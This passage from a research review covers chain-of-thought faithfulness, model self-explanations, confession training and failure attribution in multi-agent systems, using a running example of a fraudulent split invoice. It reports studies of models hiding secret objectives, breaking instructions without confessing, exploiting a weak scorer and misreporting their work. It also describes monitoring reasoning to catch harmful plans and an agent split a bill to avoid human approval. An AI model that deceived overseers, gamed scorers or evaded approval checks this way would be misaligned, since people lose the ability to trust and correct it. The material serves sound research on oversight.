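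The models often kept questioning and rechecking their answers, but this barely changed their confidence. If the checker wrote "Wait, let me make sure about this supplier" after its own boundary, someone reading the log would think it was being careful, even though the sentence had no effect on the verdict.

Scalena and colleagues call such text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the decision without affecting it. Their own follow-up suggests that the term is a little too strong. When they changed half the numbers in the text after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 72 percent of runs. When they changed half the numbers before the boundary and dropped the rest of the text, it stayed the same in only 27 percent. The earlier text matters more, but errors in the later text still changed more than a quarter of the answers. A recheck that finds no mistake does not change the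 answer, but it might have done so if there had been a mistake to catch.

The researchers also kept only cases where reasoning had greatly raised the model's confidence. On easier questions, even the early part of the text may have no influence.

### Swapping internal states

If a model changes its answer after someone edits its reasoning, it may just be rereading the edited text and keeping its answer consistent with it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, therefore left the text alone and changed the numbers the network computes while writing a step.

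The puzzles use invented names. For example, a model might be told that Dax's friend is Wug, that Wug's employer is Blick and that Fep's employer is Tolm, and then be asked to name the employer of Dax's friend. It writes "Step 1: Wug" and answers "Blick". The experimenters then run a version in which Dax's friend is Fep, and save the model's internal state as it writes "Fep". They insert this state into the original run at the word "Wug". If the model now answers "Tolm", the content of the step influenced the answer, because a model that was merely disturbed by the change would be unlikely to give exactly that name.

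For Qwen3-4B, a small model, swapping a step's internal state produced the predicted answer 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent when the same state was inserted at a random position. Editing the text of the same steps produced the predicted answer 88.2 percent of the time, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness. Part of the gap may instead come from imperfect swaps, because swapping the internal state of the underlying fact in the prompt, which the answer had to depend on, produced the predicted answer only 83 percent of the time.

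The even smaller Qwen3-1.7B had a rate of 54.8 percent. Its rate fell from 68 percent for two-step puzzles to 30 percent for six-step ones, so a reader could learn less about the answer from each step as the written reasoning got longer. Qwen3-4B showed no such decline.

### How much of the prompt's influence passes through the text

These tests need a specially built task or a planted hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) proposes measures that work for any task. It treats a run as a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A, and examines whether the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought (P → C → A) or directly (P → A). A faithful chain of thought must meet three conditions.

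- Sufficiency: the text leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: for someone who has the text, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the text would change the answer.

To measure completeness, the researchers block the model's access to the prompt while it writes the answer, and compare its answer probabilities with the normal ones. If the two differ greatly, the prompt was influencing the answer directly. Alternatively, they calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each word, then add up the shares for the prompt and the chain of thought separately.

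The measures were checked on two models that had clearly different results on a hint test. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so in 54.3 percent. The measures based on entropy and sensitivity ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, matching the hint test, but the blocking measure of necessity reversed the order. This is a weak check because, with only two models, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

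A chain of thought can also be complete in this sense without citing an influence as a reason. If the checker copies "supplier verified" into its notes but justifies its verdict by the order number, the phrase still influences the verdict through the notes, and an investigator would at least find it there.

### Beliefs and actions in 200 runs

Most of these experiments concern single questions. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that acts repeatedly. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid written out as text. It reasoned before every move, and the researchers analysed 200 runs with 3,194 steps.

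They used activation probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal numerical states, which other researchers use to look for collusion in groups. These probes estimated where the agent "believed" it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers also inferred from the agent's choices how much it valued each situation. The belief-action gap is

R = maxₐ′ E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

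where a is the move the agent made, a′ ranges over all four moves, g is the inferred value of the situation a move leads to, and E averages over the situations that the probes consider possible. If R is zero, the agent made the best move by its own lights. The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning.

This suggests that reasoning brought the agent's actions closer to its beliefs and preferences, but the inferred values are not very reliable. They predicted only 29 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four moves. The researchers also estimated the values separately for each condition, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

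Their results on timing don't depend on those values. For 1,276 decisions, they forced a choice at many points in the reasoning, and the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions the text also announced a choice, and the preference had almost always settled before the announcement, typically 523 tokens earlier. A sentence such as "I'll go left" therefore usually reported a choice that had already formed.

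Added text could still change the agent's choice. The researchers inserted a sentence asserting that the agent's second-favourite move was correct. The agent always switched to that move when it was less than 70 percent confident in its original choice, and still switched in 62.5 percent of cases when it was at least 95 percent confident. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6 percent of the time. Pushing the agent's internal state toward another move worked in 3.6 percent of cases, no better than pushing it in a random direction. Replacing the entire internal state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning redirected the choice in 20.8 percent of cases.

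The swaps in the name puzzles may have worked better than these edits because of where they were made. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed the exact step that held the relevant name, while Okcu and colleagues changed the end of a long text, where the agent could still draw on everything it had written earlier. A failed edit therefore doesn't show that the internal state was irrelevant.

In three cases the agent walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. So showing that the checker "knew" the account number was new does not show that this knowledge affected its verdict.

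### Asking the agent afterwards

When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, it produces the explanation in a new computation, which starts from the text of the run. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) stresses that nothing guarantees this computation uses the internal state behind the original decision. The model could instead make up a plausible story from the answer. An explanation that leaves out a cause isn't necessarily disconnected from it, since the model might draw on the cause without naming it.

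*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a simple example involving Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the sum with other calculations. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school.

A self-critical explanation isn't a sign of accuracy either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing, learned the correct answer and then explained their reasoning. They blamed the text or the set-up for their mistakes in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, but in separate sessions it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six.

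In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues test explanations by what they predict. An automated investigator finds odd behaviour in a model's responses, proposes causes, edits the prompt and samples new responses. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused it. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

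The researchers then showed a predictor model the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read internal states did not improve its predictions. The tools usually detected both the feature and the behaviour, but their output almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

Training a model to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour worked better, including on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. However, when Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same data, it predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. They found no evidence that a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks. Free-form explanations from models trained to write them helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims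 that were often wrong.

Self-explanations can still be useful. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), they raised other models' accuracy in predicting a model's behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and explanations by the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Chains of thought gave similar results. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could give an edit to an input that would change their decision, and larger models succeeded more often. Prompting models to reason from a rationale made their answers look more like human ones but less faithful.

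These findings are compatible. A model's explanation can be informative because the model is good at guessing what affects models like itself, as a well-informed outsider would be. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest treating self-descriptions as claims that must be consistent with behaviour. If the checker says it relied on the order number, the firm can test this by changing the order number, leaving "verified" in place, and seeing whether the checker still passes the entries.

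### Training models to admit misconduct

A model may also hide a reason it could report. Agents have given false accounts of what they did in real incidents, and researchers have tried to train models not to do this.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it answered truthfully when asked whether its answer had been correct. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective in its instructions, such as booking only one airline's flights even when they cost far more, and told it not to reveal the objective.

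When questioned afterwards, the trained model almost always admitted that it had a secret objective. In runs where it had no such objective, it falsely admitted to one 0 to 1 percent of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of admissions that are true, was 0.98 out of 1. The untrained model never admitted anything and scored 0. Details were harder to obtain, and repeated questioning recovered 28 to 100 percent of them, depending on the task.

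The model's admissions were about its instructions, whether or not it followed them. It completed the secret objective in 45 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the task. If the firm's reader agent had secret instructions to split invoices, this training might lead it to admit them. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would also admit a habit it had picked up in training that isn't in its instructions.

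OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for having a model report on its own conduct. After answering, the model writes a separate report that lists its instructions, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainty. During training, another model scores this report only for honesty. The score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a violation.

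OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4 percent of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, so if the model had broken its instructions in half of them, it would have failed to admit 8.8 percent of its violations. The announcement gives no average rate of false confessions, which an investigator would also need to judge how much a confession proves.

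In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both answers and confessions. The trained model learned to exploit the scorer in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, presumably because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to score well on honesty. Confessions missed violations mostly because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't notice its mistake. A checker that never thought to compare bank accounts would have nothing to confess unless its instructions mentioned the accounts.

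### Reports about internal states

Confessions describe a model's conduct, which it can often reconstruct from the text of the run. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can report on their internal states. The researchers took the pattern of numbers associated with a concept that the text did not contain, such as "all caps", and added it to the model's internal state. They told the model that this might happen and asked whether it noticed anything. In control trials, they added no pattern.

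*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts the success rate of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at about 20 percent, with almost no false reports. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeats the experiment with 821 concepts. A Qwen model detected 3.6 to 53.9 percent of the added concepts and a Llama model 4.3 to 31.7 percent, depending on the layer of the network. Neither model gave a false report, but with only 30 and 50 control trials, their true false-report rates could still be as high as about 10 and 6 percent, respectively. The models often detected an added concept but named the wrong one.

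A model's tendency to refuse requests may lower the detection rates. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites an experiment in which weakening that tendency raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false reports from 0 to 7.3 percent.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether such detection is introspection. The original test had only normal and altered trials, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was unusual. They added trials in which an odd prompt pushed the model toward a concept without changing its internals. Four models with public weights often reported these as tampering, even though the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did equally well.

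Even a model that reliably detects tampering might be unable to say why it made an ordinary decision. Explaining the checker's decision requires knowing how much weight the word "verified" had. That word was an ordinary part of its input, and no foreign pattern was present.

### Explanation or evidence

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has verified it. They require that the stated steps affect the conclusion, that the conclusion depends on them, that they leave out no critical cause, and that they are sound. Hint tests show that the steps can leave out a critical cause, and steps written after the model has settled on an answer may have no effect on it. Yet Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it judged that 21.7 percent of them, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, relied on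 the text as an account of the model's reasoning.

They still recommend using chain of thought for monitoring, which requires less than a full explanation. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), whenever a harmful action needs reasoning, the text has to contain only the incriminating part, in a form a monitor can read. The argument for expecting this is that some tasks are too long for a model to solve internally, so it has to use the text as working memory.

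The experiments give this argument some support. In the name puzzles, most of Qwen3-4B's written steps contributed to its answers. Scalena and colleagues found that on problems where reasoning helped, damaging the text before the boundary usually ruined the answer. But Qwen3-1.7B declined sharply on longer puzzles, which counts against relying on this argument for weak models. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adds that even when text contributes to an answer, it may leave out other processes that also do.

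*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested models on medical diagnoses too difficult for them to make without writing out their reasoning. The patient's sex strongly influenced the diagnosis, but this influence almost never appeared in the written reasoning. Because the models needed that reasoning to reach an answer, they could not have chosen the answer first and then made up reasons for it, as was usually assumed in earlier failures.

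Even when a task requires written reasoning, something can influence the result without it. The checker might need to write out a comparison of forty invoice lines with an order, but the word "verified" can sway it without any written reasoning. A clean chain of thought is therefore better evidence against an elaborate plan to avoid the approval than against a bias from a single word. Even the evidence against an elaborate plan may weaken. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that as models learn to do more reasoning internally, fewer tasks will require them to write it down.

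An investigator can learn more from the presence of an incriminating sentence in an agent's chain of thought than from its absence. If the reader agent's chain of thought included "two entries will stay under the limit" before it split the invoice, the investigator would have strong grounds to suspect that the limit was its reason. The sentence would not be conclusive, because the agent might have split the invoice without that thought.

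### When another agent reads the text

The checker's chain of thought is normally for its own use, while its message "both entries match" is for the payer. The experiments described so far tested what models wrote in their reasoning or told a questioner, not what agents tell each other. The nearest evidence comes from Young, who compared models' reasoning with the answers they gave to users. Based on keyword counts, the reasoning acknowledged the hint about 87.5 percent of the time, and the answers did so about 28.6 percent of the time.

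Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress it in their answers. A more ordinary explanation is that answers are short and nobody asked the models what influenced them. Keyword matching also can't distinguish mentioning a hint from admitting its effect. Either way, an investigator who has only the messages between agents will probably miss influences that the agents' reasoning would have revealed.

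The message "both entries match" may also poorly explain why the checker passed the entries and still be the reason the payer paid them. The investigator therefore has to test both whether the message accurately explains the checker's decision and whether it caused the payer's action.

Okcu and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how strongly text can steer the agent that reads it. They gave the agent in the grid reasoning from a different situation, where another move had been right. On average, the agent then assigned that other move a probability of 60 to 67 percent, and the move it had actually made only 13 to 17 percent. But the borrowed reasoning was presented as the agent's own. The payer might give less weight to a message it knows comes from the checker, or more if its instructions tell it to trust the checker. The firm could test this by changing the message and running the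 payer again.

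## Finding the responsible agent and step: reading records against re-running them

Changing the checker's message and running the payer again requires a working copy of the whole system, so most researchers who look for the source of a failure start with the record. In this task, which they call failure attribution, a person or a language model reads the record of a failed run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the step to blame for the failure. A smaller group replays the run, usually with one step changed. Both approaches require first deciding what makes a step decisive.

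### Two definitions of the decisive step

The most common definition comes from Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, restate it as a formula. For each step i of a failed run τ, let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step i and everything after it had unfolded from there. The decisive step is

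i* = min { i : τ⁽ⁱ⁾ succeeds }

This is the earliest step whose correction would have reversed the failure.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition for their own collection, TraceElephant. Their decisive step is the earliest one after which failure is inevitable:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

On this view, an early mistake is not decisive as long as a later agent still has the job of catching it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier overlooks it two steps later, Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until that point.

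The two definitions can assign responsibility for the false invoice to different agents, even when applied to the same events. Suppose the failure is that the firm paid a bill of more than $10,000 without approval, and that the checker was instructed to flag any invoice the reader had split. If the reader had made a single entry, the payer would have seen $18,400 and asked a person. No change to an earlier step would have prevented the failure, so the reader is responsible under the Who&When definition. But after the reader made two entries, the checker could still have flagged them. The unapproved payment became inevitable only when the checker sent the message "both entries match", so the checker is responsible under the TraceElephant definition.

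Without that instruction, the checker would have had no duty to catch the split, and the blame would return to the reader. The TraceElephant verdict therefore depends on the agents' job descriptions as well as on the record, though the formula doesn't show this. A language model draws its words at random, so once in a thousand runs the payer might have stopped to ask about two equal entries from one supplier. If the formula were taken literally, failure would then become inevitable only when the money left, and the last agent to act would be blamed for almost every failure. Considering who had the duty to catch the mistake avoids that result.

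The Who&When definition tends to shift blame toward early steps, because a sufficiently clever action early in a run can prevent almost any later failure. For example, the reader agent might have saved the money by writing "this account number is new" beside its entries, although nobody had asked it to look at account numbers.

The answer also depends on what counts as the failure. If it is the loss of the money and not the missing approval, a single entry would only have sent the bill to a person. Deciding whether the reader's step is decisive then requires guessing whether that person would have noticed the account.

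### What models find by reading

Who&When contains 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, a system called CaptainAgent had assembled a team of agents for the task. In the other 58, an orchestrator directed the fixed team of agents in a system called Magentic-One. The tasks were questions that required web searches and other tools. Experts settled on one responsible agent and one decisive step for each run.

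Early results were poor. According to figures Liao and colleagues collected, a language model that read a whole Magentic-One record at once named the right agent 48 percent of the time and the right step 5 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for guessing the step at random. For the CaptainAgent runs, the model named the right agent 60 percent of the time and the right step 16 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for guessing the step at random.

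Part of the problem was that the records in Who&When stored what each agent wrote but not what it had been shown. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the failures from such records. In the invoice case, such a record would contain the message "both entries match" but would not show whether the checker had received the invoice itself or only the reader's table. If the checker had only the table, it may have had no way to tell that the two entries came from one bill, and the fault would lie in the hand-over.

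For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues used a program placed between the agents and their language models to store every request and reply. They collected 220 failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, and they treated its planning and tool-using parts as separate components. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then searched the records, looking up individual steps as needed.

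| What GPT-4o could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Record without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The full record also includes the agents' instructions and the system's design, which the last row leaves out. Missing information affected identification of the responsible step much more than identification of the responsible agent. This makes sense because a reader can often guess from the agents' roles which one failed, but needs to know what an agent saw to tell when it went wrong.

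In these tests GPT-4o also had the correct answer to the task, or the software test results for coding tasks. Without that help, its accuracy fell to 59.1 percent for the agent and 26.1 percent for the step. Someone investigating the invoice knows that the money went to the wrong account, so the higher figures are the relevant ones there. Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In the Magentic-One runs, GPT-4o found 8 percent of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of a run and 52 percent of those in the last third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until many steps later.

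Newer models do better. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the 126 CaptainAgent runs to eleven language models, with each step cut to 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 found the decisive step in 45.2 percent of the runs, against 11.9 percent for random guessing, but the data do not show that it is better than the next three models. In repeated tests outside the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2 and 50.0 percent. Liao and colleagues give 19 percent for random guessing on the same runs, so a gap of a few points between papers means little.

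Liao and colleagues reached 50.0 percent on the CaptainAgent runs and 32.8 percent on the Magentic-One runs by giving GPT-4o a more careful procedure. The model starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back which earlier outputs fed into it. It marks where an error enters, where agents pass it on and where it is corrected. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents repeat the same futile action. These searches produce at most four candidate steps, and the model then assesses whether fixing each one would have saved the run.

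These were the best published step scores on Who&When, but the lead was small. On the 58 Magentic-One runs, the improvement over the previous best method was two runs. Three newer models scored lower than GPT-4o with the same procedure, which suggests that its instructions suit GPT-4o in particular.

The definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, but in the last stage of the procedure, too, the model only estimates this from the record. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) likewise relies on estimates from the record and never carries out the correction. One model proposes a step, several others vote on it, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, and the researchers train the first model on the result.

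### Weak tools, or no single right answer?

Calling a method weak because it misses the origin of a failure half the time assumes that each failure has one true origin. Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt this assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They hired three experts to read the 289 records of failed runs in a collection called MP-Bench. The experts worked independently and marked every step they thought had led to the failure, giving a reason and the action they would have preferred. A long record took each of them about half an hour.

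Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, 27.8 percent by two, and 56.1 percent by only one. Any two experts disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases. Some of this disagreement seems to come from different expectations about the right approach. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web first and call its first line of code a mistake, while another considers the code a reasonable start.

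According to In and colleagues, the low scores on earlier collections came from the demand for a single answer, not from weak models. To test this, they asked each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and compared this ranking with one based on how many experts had marked each step. Their score has a maximum of 1 and rewards putting the steps with the most agreement first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, scoring 0.79 on the short records and 0.44 on the long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for a random ranking.

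The experts' disagreement supports only part of the conclusion. They did not have to choose one decisive step, so a strict expert might mark ten steps and a lenient one two, even if both would name the same step as the worst. TraceElephant's three annotators, who did have to choose one step under a shared definition, agreed more. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the agent, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a score of 0.44 on long records, weak models could also be a large part of the explanation.

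Progress on Who&When is further evidence that the tools were weak. Better models and methods raised accuracy in identifying the responsible step in the CaptainAgent runs from 16 percent to about 50 percent while the experts' labels stayed the same, so ambiguous labels cannot have been the main obstacle in 2025. They may well account for much of the remaining error, but none of these studies separates the mistakes of today's models from cases where a reasonable expert would have agreed with the model.

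An investigator can avoid some of the difficulty by stating their definition of responsibility and reporting several candidates. People who define responsibility differently could still agree that the reader split the bill and that the checker, which was required to flag split bills, did not flag it. Reading the records may not be enough to settle the factual question of whether either step changed the outcome.

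### Running it again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp put this objection most sharply in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (November 2026). They argue that a person who reads a finished record cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They cite an earlier study of 150 records in which failures to verify results were also frequent in successful runs. If the checker never compares bank accounts, that omission will be in the record of every failure, including those it did not cause.

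Replay tests the claim directly. The basic procedure is as follows.

1. Restore the agents and their surroundings to the state just before step t.
2. Replace the action at step t with a different one.
3. Let the same agents continue on their own, and note whether the run succeeds.
4. Repeat the first three stages many times, because the agents may act differently each time.
5. Do all of this again with the original action at step t, as a control.
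6. Subtract the control's success rate from the success rate with the new action.

Suppose the invoice firm has a copy of its system connected to a simulated bank. It restores the run at two points, continues it 20 times for each action, and counts a continuation as a success if no unapproved payment goes out.

| Restored to just before | Action at that step | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's entries | Two entries (control) | 8 |
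| Reader's entries | Two entries, supplier's name in capitals | 9 |
| Reader's entries | One entry of $18,400 | 20 |
| Checker's message | "Both entries match" (control) | 0 |
| Checker's message | "One invoice, total above the limit" | 20 |

With two entries, the control case, the checker stops the payment in 8 of 20 runs (40 percent), only because it generates a new answer each time. With a single entry, every run succeeds, so the effect is 100 − 40 = 60 percentage points. Because there are so few runs, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 33 to 78 points. Writing the name in capitals succeeds in 45 percent of runs, an effect of 5 points, or one run. Without the control, the firm might have considered it a partial remedy.

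In the controls, the system still recovered in 8 of 20 runs after the reader's entries, so failure was not yet inevitable, but it never recovered after the checker's message. The table therefore supports the reader as the decisive step under the Who&When definition and the checker under TraceElephant's. Failure may not have been inevitable even after the checker's message, because a true recovery rate of up to about 14 percent could still produce no recovery in 20 runs.

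Xia and colleagues object that changing one step often changes the later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents, so replay can identify different steps as responsible in different reruns. This is a good reason not to trust a single rerun. Averaging over many runs deals with the random variation, but the later changes are part of the effect covered by the Who&When definition.

### When every earlier step looks like a cause

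*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) can test a step even when the investigator doesn't know what the correct action would have been. The program resamples the agent's action at step t from the same state and measures how often the bad outcome returns. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the agent's history or switch to another model from that step on.

Drawing a step again also redraws the decisions that follow it. Suppose the reader chose a file name before it made its entries. If the firm restores the run to that point, the reader chooses a new name, but it also decides again whether to split the bill, and the checker decides again whether to pass it. Unapproved payments become less common because of these later decisions, but the file name looks like a cause.

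Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step where a new draw still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In the invoice run, a new draw of the checker's message may still prevent the payment, but a new draw of the payer's action does not if the payer always pays matched entries below the limit. The checker's message is then the point of commitment. This rule will often agree with TraceElephant's definition, because both are based on the last chance of recovery.

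Shah's main example is a customer-service agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, pays it and tells the customer. The program identifies the decision to refund, not the later call that moved the money. However, the only tests against a known answer used small artificial models with three steps, in which Shah had planted the cause. These tests show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but not how often it finds the right step in a real run.

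### Sharing the credit between two steps

The unapproved payment would not have happened without both the reader's split and the checker's pass. Testing each step separately misstates how much each contributed, and Shah uses the Shapley value to divide the effect between the two steps.

Suppose that, when re-run, the reader splits such a bill half the time and the checker passes a split bill 60% of the time. Let v be the probability of an unapproved payment when we keep the original actions at certain steps and re-run the others.

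- Neither step fixed: v = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3
- Only the reader's split fixed: v = 0.6
- Only the checker's pass fixed: v = 0.5
- Both fixed: v = 1

Resampling only the reader's action lowers the probability from 1 to 0.5, and resampling only the checker's lowers it from 1 to 0.6. These reductions of 0.5 and 0.4 add up to 0.9, but resampling both actions lowers the probability by only 0.7, so adding the separate reductions counts some of the improvement twice.

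A step's Shapley value is the average amount by which fixing it raises the probability, taken over both orders in which the two steps can be fixed. Fixing the reader's split raises the probability by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 if it comes first and by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it comes second, for an average of 0.4. Fixing the checker's pass raises it by 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, for an average of 0.3. Unlike degrees of responsibility, these values add up to the total effect of 0.7.

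In Shah's test, a failure occurred only if two steps both went wrong, and the total effect was known to be 0.91, so each step's share should have been 0.455. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps, and about 0 for a third step that had no influence. Longer runs take a lot of computation to analyse, because 30 steps can be fixed or redrawn in more than a billion combinations. Shah therefore samples random orders of the steps instead of trying every order, and reports the remaining uncertainty.

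The more consistently an agent makes a mistake, the less blame this method assigns to it, so these shares do not measure how wrong each agent's action was. If the reader's instructions make it split every two-item bill, drawing its action again never helps, and the same calculation gives the reader 0 and the checker 0.4. To detect a consistent mistake, the investigator has to force the agent to take a different action.

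### Grading diagnoses by whether they work

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) force a different action and use the result to grade other models' diagnoses. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged goods. The simulation is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same results. Before each test, the program repeats all the recorded actions and confirms that every observation matches the original exactly.

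Thirteen language models each read 62 failed runs averaging 66 steps. They were told that each run had failed but not why. For each run, a model chose one step and a replacement action, and the original agent then continued from there five times. Canale and Soulis also ran five continuations with the agent's original action at that step, and subtracted their success rate from the success rate with the replacement.

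The best model, Grok 4.7, improved the success rate by 51.3 points, with an interval from 40 to 63. None of the differences between the models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the runs were never repaired by any model. As a control, the researchers restored runs at random steps and repeated the agent's own action, and 27.7 percent succeeded. Without this control, a worthless diagnosis would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

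The results also show how much grading by labels can mislead. Canale and Soulis cite Naagarajan and Streif (2026), who found that always naming the last step was correct 67 to 96 percent of the time on the collections they examined. In *ReplayRCA*, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose the step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last one. GPT-6 Astra came eighth by actual repairs, but it would have come first if Canale and Soulis had graded the models by whether they named the step that most other models chose.

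In one 44-step run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the simulation's final check found that an email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and for each of them the run succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five when the agent repeated its original action. Two models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to success in three of five. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and none of its five continuations succeeded, although three of five did when the agent repeated its original refund. Repeating the original action presumably worked better at step 42 than at step 43 because the agent could then write the email again.

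Canale and Soulis selected failures that suit replay, keeping only those in which the agent had failed at least two of three new attempts and rarely recovered when restarted. This left about half of the clean failures they had collected. A one-off failure caused by chance would not have qualified. The firm may not know whether its false invoice was such a failure until it runs the system again.

TraceElephant used a more modest replay test. GPT-4o proposed up to three candidate steps, and Chen and colleagues changed the agent's input at each one, then watched only the next three steps to see whether the error returned. This raised accuracy in identifying the responsible step from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, and the responsible agent from 65.9 to 66.7 percent. They stopped after three steps because many failures came from flaws in a system's design, so even a good correction might not save the whole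 run. The test can therefore confirm that a change removes a local error, but not that the error caused the failure.

### Is it still the same run?

Replay assumes that the restored system is in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of the language model, so that only the environment could vary. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each one five times. The restored copies were identical to the saved state and behaved identically to one another in all 24 cases. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

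The saved state lacked only the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. All five copies started from the same wrong position, so comparing them with each other did not reveal the error. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, every restored run matched the original. They want anyone who publishes a replay to report how often restored runs match an unedited original. They found no earlier work on agents that reported this rate.

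How closely a re-run must match the original depends on the claim. An investigator needs the same random numbers to reconstruct exactly what would have happened on the day of the invoice. An investigator who is comparing success rates over many runs only needs events to have the same probabilities as before, so a new random sequence may be harmless. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, none of the differences changed the final result because the program retried a failed tool, but an agent might have reacted to the failure differently.

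In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) looked for hidden differences in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They re-ran the recorded code from 71 failed runs by a GPT-4o agent, without using a language model. A replay passed if it produced the same printed text, database changes and test results. With the documented settings, 42 runs passed. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 passed.

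Most of this gap of 26 came from the printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and test results, the gap shrank to 4. The text may not matter for recorded code, but a live agent reads it and might respond to it, so skipping the text comparison is risky when the agent has to make new decisions.

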